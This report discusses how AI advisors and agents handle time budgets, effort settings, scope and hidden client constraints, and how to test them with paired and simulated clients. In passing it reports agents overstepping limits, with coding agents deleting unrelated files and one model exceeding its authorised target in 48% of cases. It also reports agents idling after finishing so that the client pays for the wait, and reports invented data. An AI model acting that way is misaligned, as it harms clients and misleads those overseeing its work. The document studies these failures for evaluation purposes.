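| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times more |
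|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was told to work. It ran over on 79% of requests for the shortest work times and stopped early on 89% of requests for the longest. On one hard question with a limit of 75 seconds, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. The instruction gave a working time rather than a deadline, so the agents might have treated "I need this by noon" more strictly.

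Agents that finished on time did not always work the whole time. The researchers read 49 of Astra's on-time runs on practical tasks and found that the agent was still making progress near the end in only 11. In 24 it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14 it had apparently finished and then waited until the time was up, and a client paying by the hour would have paid for that wait.

Extra time improved the score on only about a quarter of the tasks. On nearly two thirds, an agent scored the same on its longest run as on its shortest. On one computer task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes of work and 100% when asked for an hour.

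Before starting, the agents usually overestimated how long they would take, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Lin and colleagues found optimism instead, but they tested older models and asked about remaining costs partway through a job. No single correction would fix both errors. An advisor that quotes the clinic two days for a study should therefore promise a usable draft well before then.

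Seeing how much time is left seems to help AI agents work under a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents negotiated under limits of four to six minutes. All of them knew the limit, but those that also saw the remaining time at every turn had an advantage.

### When the model has to judge for itself

Clients rarely say how hard an advisor should think. Many AI models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before and between actions, and someone has to choose it before knowing whether more reasoning will help.

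In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting for eight models without giving them a spending limit. To isolate waste, they looked at tasks that a model solved at every level. On such software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as its effort increased. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. But with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna took 21.5 steps per task instead of 5.4 and cost 4.6 times as much.

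More effort sometimes coincided with worse results. At its highest tested effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five computer terminal tasks it had failed at a lower setting, but failed eight it had solved there. However, each task ran only once per setting, and repeated runs on another benchmark suggested that chance could explain such reversals. The evidence that extra effort wastes money is much stronger than the evidence that it worsens results.

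The models couldn't reliably choose the right setting from a description of the task. A simpler policy of starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after the answer failed a check worked better. It matched or beat the success rate of the highest setting for every model and benchmark, and cost less for most of the proprietary models.

An advisor can seldom check its advice this way. For example, it can confirm the price of a booking system, but not whether the receptionists will get used to it.

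Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, propose a measure of wasted effort:

wasted effort = (actual cost − least cost that would succeed) ÷ least cost that would succeed

In their motivating example, an agent asked to copy one icon on a website spends several minutes rereading the project before changing two lines. They propose that the agent estimate what a task needs, do the minimum, and look further only if a check fails. In a simulation of 121 edits, this cost 85% less than the strongest standard approach and 16% less than a more selective one. GPT-4o, now an old model, also read more than it needed to when tested, but to a lesser degree.

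The measure suits tasks that either succeed or fail, but it can make a small waste look serious. If the advisor does the analysis for the $200 decision when the memo would be enough, the measure gives ($40 − $2) ÷ $2 = 19, yet the owner is only $8 worse off.

Irrelevant features of a question can also cause excess reasoning. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), unnecessary reasoning grew almost in proportion to the number of multiple-choice options, although most of them were distractors. Some models found the right answer, then kept reasoning and abandoned it. An advisor may do better to rule out unsuitable systems first than to deliberate over all twenty.

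Models are better at checking the date when they need it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) examined conversations that resumed after a break. When the user left out the date, four reasoning models checked a clock in 93.5% of their responses, compared with 17.9% when the user supplied it. A fifth model checked only once in 42 responses. Most of these models could therefore work out how much time was left before 31 March if they had a clock and still had the deadline.

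### Work nobody asked for

An advisor can also misjudge the scope of a job. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where researchers can see exactly which changes an agent made.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions outside the tasks' scope, such as deleting unrelated files. When the instructions stated what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never overstepped. When the researchers removed that statement, its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. A test that states the limits can therefore miss the overstepping that matters most when a client doesn't state them.

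Newer models may be more restrained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did.

Unrequested work takes up the client's time even when it does no damage. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that larger changes take longer to review. Extra checking by the AI can lead to more unrequested work. In one case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent working alone wrote a 24-line fix that passed every test. With a reviewer and a critic added, the reviewer raised a hypothetical problem, the agent wrote new code to deal with it, and the resulting 32-line version failed.

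A question isn't a request for more work either. Under the grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), "Why is this slow?" is a request for a diagnosis, so an agent that rewrites the code has done more than it was asked to do. If the clinic's owner asks why patients aren't getting reminders, the advisor should explain that the phone numbers are out of date and offer to correct them.

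### Professional tasks with less context

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of AI on professional work, mostly avoids the problem of missing information by giving the models a full brief. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations and came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. More reasoning effort improved the work of o3 and GPT-5, the two models tested at several effort levels.

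In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context.

The experiment tested only GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, and it did not test budgets or deadlines separately. Some of the decline may reflect formatting requirements that GPT-5 was no longer given. The result still suggests that scores on fully specified tasks overstate how well a model would handle a two-line request.

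*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes *GDPWorks*, a later set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations and longer jobs. The median task would take an expert 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks, and the typical task comes with six files instead of one.

*DAYJOB* (2026) is closer to the experiment with shorter instructions, because its 130 healthcare and finance tasks assume context that colleagues would share. In one task, a patient's chart records slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, and the model must rule out a torn artery before any discharge. The warning signs are in the chart, so anyone who judged the effort required from the request alone could miss how much was at stake.

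More reasoning can't supply a fact that only the client knows. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and let agents ask for it. On one set of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete with full instructions, the model completed 47% without the missing information and 78% when it could ask.

### If AI labour is nearly free

A sceptic could argue that advisors will soon not need to decide how much work a client's money and time justify. If AI work costs almost nothing, the advisor can do the full study every time, and choosing between a memo and a study wastes effort.

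The sceptic is largely right about the computing bill, but the owner still has to read the result. Suppose the advisor's work is free and instant, the owner's time is worth $60 an hour, and the memo takes 5 minutes to read and check, the analysis 30 minutes and the study 3 hours. With $200 at stake, the memo is worth $135 after subtracting the cost of the owner's time, the analysis $140 and the study $10. Free labour makes the analysis slightly better than the memo, but the study becomes the best choice only when more than $1,500 is at stake.

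GDPval's figures show how much checking can matter. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, but experts preferred its work only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews the model's attempt and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the expected time is:

model's time + review time + chance of redoing it × expert's time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

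The 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold once review and correction are counted. An instantaneous GPT-5 would have raised that only to 1.14. A model that never needed correcting would make the job 3.6 times as fast, but review would then take 96% of the remaining time. The graders who were timed were seeing each task for the first time, so a client who knows the subject might review the work more quickly.

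Clients can't safely skip the checking yet. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three AI research agents 70 consulting tasks with realistic errors planted in the documents. Only 13% to 16% of the reports met the standard for acceptance. Newer agents now exist, but the mistakes included invented data and calculation errors that carried through a whole report, neither of which a client would spot by skimming.

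Deadlines still matter too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still too slow for an owner who has a supplier on the phone.

The sceptic can fairly reply that an advisor could do the two-day study and hand over a single page. More work by the advisor then need not mean more reading for the client, and as computing gets cheaper this will often be the right approach, provided the deadline allows it. The owner still has to decide whether to believe the page, so the advisor should put some of the extra work into making it easy to check. For the clinic, the advisor could quote each supplier's cancellation terms beside its price and put the full comparison in a separate file.

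## Testing whether advice fits the client's situation

An advisor that recommends a small booking system to a low-budget clinic has given good advice, but the recommendation alone doesn't show a grader whether the advisor knew the budget. The advisor may have learned it from an old invoice or by asking the owner, or it may have recommended the small system as it would to anyone.

An AI advisor can often give suitable advice by luck, without learning all of the client's requirements. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tested AI agents that recommended books to a simulated reader, who stated one requirement at the start and gave the others only when asked. Agents that obtained every requirement recommended a suitable book 98% of the time. Those that missed at least one did so 52% of the time, because popular books often met requirements the agent hadn't asked about.

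Repeating a test removes some of this luck. In the same study, the average success rate was 76% for a single attempt, but the chance of succeeding four times in a row was 58%. But repetition doesn't expose an advisor that always makes the same guess. If the test clinic has a low budget, an advisor that recommends the small system to everyone will pass every time.

### Two clients with the same request

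A paired test sends the advisor an identical request from two clients whose hidden constraints call for different advice. Suppose one clinic can spend $4,000 in the first year and another can spend $15,000, and both owners write, "Which online booking system should we buy?" The advisor passes only if it recommends the right system to each clinic. An advisor that always recommends the cheaper system is right for half the clients but passes none of the pairs. One that picks between the two systems at random is also right for half the clients, but passes a quarter of the pairs.

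The advisor needs a way to tell the two owners apart, such as reading an invoice in a folder or asking the owner questions. If it can do neither, it can still pass by giving a conditional recommendation. Both owners would get the same reply, but each could use it to choose the right system. The test should therefore score the system each owner ends up with rather than whether the replies differ.

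The two clients should differ only in the constraint, which is hard to arrange when an AI model plays them. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) warns that changing one trait of a simulated person can shift others that the prompt doesn't mention. A model playing an owner with a small budget might also act as if it knew less about software, and the advisor might respond to that. Writing the same experience and manner into both descriptions should reduce the problem, and a fixed script avoids it.

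### Two controls

An advisor that asks every client about the budget would pass every pair, including clients who had already stated it. The test therefore needs a control in which the request states the constraint: "Which online booking system should we buy? We can spend $4,000 in the first year." Asking this owner about the budget would waste their time.

This control also shows whether the advisor can use a constraint it has been given. Narasimhan and Narasimhan wrote 150 requests for books and varied only when the reader revealed the requirements. The averages below are across four models and include only the requests that at least one book could satisfy.

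| What the reader reveals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 97.5% |
| One requirement at the start, the rest when asked | 75.6% |
| Some requirements never | 28.3% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the only frontier model among the four tested. It succeeded at least 99% of the time when it knew every requirement, but 42% to 46% of the time when it had to ask, the lowest rate of the four. In 40% to 49% of the trials that called for questions, it obtained no further requirements. It succeeded in all 101 trials in which it obtained all of them. Telling it to ask about unstated requirements raised its success rate by 59 percentage points, so it was able to ask but often didn't by default. The test doesn't measure how well it asks, because questions carried no penalty and one broad question could reveal everything.

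*CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask for clarification and scores them on both vague and complete requests. An advisor that always asked would score 100% on the vague requests and zero on the complete ones. CLEAT's agent asked for clarification on 86% of the vague requests and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases overall. Other methods with similar asking rates could differ substantially in how well they judge when to ask.

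*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) includes a similar control in 192 booking situations, such as reserving a table or switching phone plans. In one version, the agent already has the user's current requirement, so asking about it is needless. In another, the user is undecided and wants the agent to ask before booking. Across 17 open-weight models, those that served users better tended to ask fewer needless questions (a correlation of −0.67). GLM-4.7-Flash asked 2.44 needless questions per booking and missed about a third of the necessary ones, while Gemma 4 31B asked 0.03 and missed 18%. Real clients are harder to read because a client who leaves out the budget doesn't tell the advisor to ask about it.

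To count an advisor's needless questions, researchers must know what it could have found out without asking. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between missing details that an agent can infer from the user's history and those that only the user can supply.

The other control changes a fact that should make no difference, such as the owner's surname. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) calls this principle counterfactual invariance, which means that a response shouldn't depend on details that are causally irrelevant to the request. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) has a simple design that keeps a request for professional advice the same and varies the person's age, gender and nationality. Each has two values, so there are eight versions. If the eight people owned identical clinics, the advisor should recommend the same booking system to all of them.

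A model's answers can vary even when nothing relevant changes, so one changed recommendation proves little. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends measuring how often a harmless rewording changes the answers, as a baseline. Suppose a new surname changes the recommendation in 12% of pairs. If rephrasing one sentence changes it in 11%, the surname probably has little effect. If rephrasing changes it in only 2%, the surname probably matters. Liu applies the same idea to new information that arrives during a task, comparing a version where the user adds a requirement partway through with one where the user only repeats an old requirement at the same point.

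Someone who knows the field should choose the irrelevant facts. The clinic's town may look irrelevant, but it matters if a supplier installs its system only in certain areas.

### Scoring four advisors

Regret measures how far a client's result falls short of what a fully informed advisor would have achieved. With the payoffs used earlier, that advisor would get 80 points for a low-budget clinic and 100 for a high-budget one. Suppose four advisors each serve equal numbers of both kinds of clinic, and each question subtracts 5 points because it takes up the owner's attention. Two advisors never ask anything. The other two learn the budget and recommend the right system, but one also asks seven needless questions.

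| Advisor | Regret for a low-budget clinic | Regret for a high-budget clinic | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends the small system | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Always recommends the large system | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| Asks one useful question | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks eight questions | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The advisor that asks eight questions always recommends the right system, but it leaves clients worse off on average than the advisor that recommends the small system to everyone. A test that checked only the recommendations would rank the eight-question advisor tied for first.

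The ranking depends on the mix of clients. If 95% of the clinics have low budgets, as in the earlier comparison of policies, always recommending the small system moves into first place with a mean regret of 2.5, while the mean regret of always recommending the large one rises to 114. Always recommending the large system ranks first only when fewer than about 4% of clinics have low budgets.

Researchers can test whether an advisor tells its clients apart by including equal numbers from each group, and estimate how well it would serve its likely users by including the groups in realistic proportions. A company choosing an advisor needs to know both. The regret for each group doesn't depend on the mix, so if researchers report it, readers can calculate the overall regret for their own proportions of clients.

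*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses a less demanding standard. It compares each advisor with a reference planner that also doesn't know the client's situation and loses points for each question it asks. With equal groups of clinics, the planner would ask one question and average 85 points, so the advisor that does the same has no regret. The paper divides regret by the planner's gain over answering immediately, which is 20 points here. Always recommending the small system therefore scores 1, because it secures none of that gain. Asking eight questions scores 1.75, which is worse than not asking at all. This scaling makes it easier to combine scores from decisions with very different stakes.

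### Tests with simulated clients

Researchers can rarely find real clients whose constraints they already know, so most tests simulate the client with a script or AI model that holds facts the advisor must discover. Three tests from 2025 established much of this method, although newer models have replaced the ones they measured.

*InfoQuest* (De Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) came close to a paired test. It paired each of 500 vague messages with two simulated clients who had different goals and constraints, such as a budget that limited the choice of equipment. The client revealed at most one fact per message, and another model checked off five items as the assistant covered them. None of the eight small and mid-sized models scored close to full marks within ten exchanges. Their most common failure was to send a long list of generic suggestions instead of asking a question. But the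 score measured how well a model gathered information, so it doesn't show whether the two clients would have received suitably different advice.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated travellers who only hinted at what they wanted. For example, a traveller who preferred direct flights might mention a tightly packed schedule. For each part of the trip, a suitable option scored 0.8 and the most cost-effective suitable option scored 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 when it could offer one option for each part and 0.71 when it could offer several, even though the share of the travellers' preferences that came out in conversation fell from 27% to 15%. The score rose because the test counted only the best option offered for each part, which a real traveller would still have had to pick out from the list.

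UserBench's travellers also volunteered a preference if the conversation went several turns without progress. With the small model Qwen3-8B, they volunteered 18% of all preferences, while the model drew out 11% by asking. A test should therefore record whether the client volunteered each fact or the advisor asked for it.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated users who had hidden preferences and answered every question truthfully. The models' success rate ranged from 32% to 98% and depended heavily on the subject. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20% to 50% of the time on shopping. The models often uncovered a preference and then forgot it or applied it only in part.

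The assistant drafted a new answer after each question, up to ten times, and was counted as successful if any draft satisfied every preference. This leaves a lot of room for luck. If each draft had an independent 20% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right 89% of the time. Successive drafts aren't really independent, but a clinic choosing a booking system can still act on only one draft.

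Some newer tests use clients who reveal less. In the hardest version of τ-Rec-Books, the reader answers some questions with "I'd rather not say" but will accept or reject a proposed book. The owner of a clinic might similarly refuse to name a budget, then turn down a $600 system without explaining why. In 78% of the test's failures, the agent made its final recommendation without first proposing that book to the reader. On a subset of the tasks, agents told to propose a book first succeeded 48% to 62% of the time. Explaining to agents that a refusal or rejection points to a hidden requirement brought the success rate to between 71% and 83%. A simple scripted agent that systematically ruled out possible requirements solved every one of these tasks, so the clues were sufficient. But the test had no penalty for rejected proposals, and a busy owner would soon tire of them.

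Some simulated clients should have needs that no option meets, so that the test also covers whether the advisor tells them nothing fits. When readers stated all their requirements and no book fitted, agents with a tool for filtering the catalogue correctly recommended nothing in every trial. When some requirements stayed hidden, agents did so in only 5% of trials.

The number of questions an advisor asks is a poor measure of whether its advice fits the client. In EComAgentBench, GPT-5.4 asked the shopper something in every task, nearly always at the start, while Opus, Kimi and MiniMax models asked in only 10% to 20% of tasks, typically past the halfway point. Du and colleagues found that the models that asked early did no better on hidden requirements. Asking more questions can also lead an advisor to ask worse ones. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent could ask up to ten questions before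 writing a database query. On average, 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 concerned something unimportant, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

### What simulated clients get wrong

Simulated clients usually answer at once, know their own constraints and don't conceal them unless researchers design them to. Real clients are less helpful. Narasimhan and Narasimhan analysed 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. People volunteered 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin, gave 52% in answer to a question, and mentioned the other 12% only after hearing a suggestion. A simulated client that knows every requirement from the start and states it when asked can't reproduce requirements that emerge only after a suggestion.

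*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The customer-service agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also tended to give more details up front and complain less. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic at playing customers.

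The people in this study were also role-playing from written instructions that specified what they wanted. An owner who has never thought about a budget would be even harder to advise, so the comparison may understate the problem.

The choice of simulated client can also change an advisor's score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate varied from 67% to 76%. They also tried 18 of the retail tasks with real people in four countries. The agent succeeded with 31% of the US participants on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and with 39% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation. Chance explains some of the difference between the simulated and real results, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each,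 and extreme results tend to become less extreme when repeated.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39%) than with speakers of Standard American English (51%). The simulation predicted the agent's results less accurately for the first group. A test that uses one kind of simulated client would miss this difference.

Truthful clients also make asking look better than it is. In the scoring example, suppose some owners give the wrong budget. The mean regret of the advisor that asks one question becomes:

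mean regret = 5 + share of wrong answers × (120 + 50) ÷ 2

If one owner in ten is wrong, regret rises from 5 to 13.5. If more than about 24% are wrong, the advisor would do better to recommend the small system to everyone. A good set of simulated clients should therefore include some who don't know their budget, some who give a misleading figure and some who take two days to reply.

Simulation is still useful for comparing many advisors cheaply. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing them broadly with simulated clients, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. Researchers should report whether the advisors' ranking stays the same when people replace the simulated clients.

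### Satisfied clients and good advice

One way to test whether advice fits is to ask clients whether it suited them. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* with 64 participants, 60 of whom provided valid data. Each participant read a description of a fictional investor and played that person in a conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is now out of date. The advisor first tried to learn the investor's three main preferences. The participant then discussed four companies with it and ranked them as investments.

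The AI advisor identified 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for random guessing. The advisor nearly matched the expert on the investor who wanted growth, but scored only 53% on the one who liked risk, compared with the expert's 89%. Some participants mixed up terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and the advisor sometimes invented preferences, especially when the participant sounded unsure or contradictory. The expert spoke to only three participants for each type of investor, so the comparison is rough.

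The researchers judged the advice by comparing each participant's ranking with a ranking based on an expert's scores. A negative correlation means the two rankings tend to be in opposite order.

| Advisor | Correlation with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Not told the preferences from the first conversation | 0.11 |
| Told the preferences | 0.31 |
| Told the preferences, which were mostly right | 0.48 |
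| Told the preferences, which were mostly wrong | −0.23 |

Participants whose advisor had misunderstood the investor tended to rank the companies in the wrong order and did worse than those whose advisor knew nothing about the investor.

Participants' satisfaction didn't reflect the quality of the advice. They rated the personalised advisor 5.7 out of 7 for overall satisfaction and the other 5.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only clear difference was that they thought the personalised advisor gave them more of the financial knowledge they needed.

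A second comparison used two personalised advisors, one with an extroverted manner and one with a conscientious manner. Participants were more willing to use the extroverted advisor again (5.5 against 4.9), although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to it (0.12 against 0.26). The extroverted advisor spoke more positively about the investments and tended to overlook serious drawbacks. The paper reports no significance test for the gap in quality, so the evidence that people prefer worse advice is weaker than the evidence that they fail to recognise better advice.

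The participants judged advice for an invented person and had no money at stake. Real investors might be more careful, but they too may have to rate the advice years before they learn how it turned out. The clinic's owner would find out within weeks whether the receptionists could use the new system, so a rating collected then would be more informative than one at the end of the conversation.

### Missing details and scarce resources in medicine

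Medical advice raises the same problem, because a patient may leave out an important symptom and a hospital may lack the equipment for the best treatment. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, covers both. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), HealthBench's "context-seeking" theme tests whether a model notices that important clinical details are missing and asks for them. The "global health" theme tests whether it adapts its advice to places with different resources, customs and diseases. For example, telling a rural nurse to order a scan immediately is poor advice if the nearest scanner is a day's drive away.

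OpenAI has published how often several of its models failed to adjust to the global health context. GPT-4o failed 13.7% of the time, o3 6.2% and GPT-5-thinking 0.0%. All three models are now old, and a test that a model no longer fails can't measure further progress. The figures also don't measure whether the models ask for missing details. A model could adapt perfectly when told there is no scanner, yet never ask whether there is one. A paired test would send the same question from a rural nurse and a city hospital without stating what equipment each has, so the model would have to ask.

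### What to report separately

A single overall score hides the reasons an advisor did well or badly. In FDE-Gym, for example, a model with a mediocre system can score the same as one with a good system that bothered people. Reporting constraint violations, regret, needless questions, unstated assumptions and excess work separately avoids this. The four advisors from the scoring example differ on the first four of these:

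| | Always small | Always large | One question | Eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients whose budget the advice exceeds | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean regret | 25 | 60 | 5 | 40 |
| Needless questions per client | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Clients for whom the advisor silently assumes a budget | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Counting only violations would give the same score to the advisor that always recommends the small system and the one that asks a useful question, because a system that is too basic doesn't exceed anyone's budget. If the test counted only regret, small gains at many clinics could hide the fact that a few others can't pay their staff.

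Tests should count needless questions separately because clients value their attention differently. Liu keeps success and interruptions separate for this reason, so users can decide how many interruptions they would accept to prevent the leak of a personal detail. A reader who thinks a question adds 1 point to the owner's regret instead of 5 can then recalculate the total. The advisor that asked eight questions would have a regret of 8 instead of 40, which is lower than that of the advisor that always recommends the small system.

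To test how advisors handle assumptions, researchers can use the categories in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents. It sorts replies to incomplete requests by whether the agent shows no awareness that anything is missing, states an assumption, or asks. Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption. Yet in three of four conditions, answer quality fell further when they stated an assumption than when they showed no awareness of the gap. Agents may state assumptions more often when a request is harder, which could explain some of this. Either way, tests should give separate scores for whether an assumption is stated and whether it is correct.

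Researchers should report excess work in money and time. If the ten-minute memo and the two-day study would both lead the clinic to choose the same system, the study's excess is $598 and almost two days.
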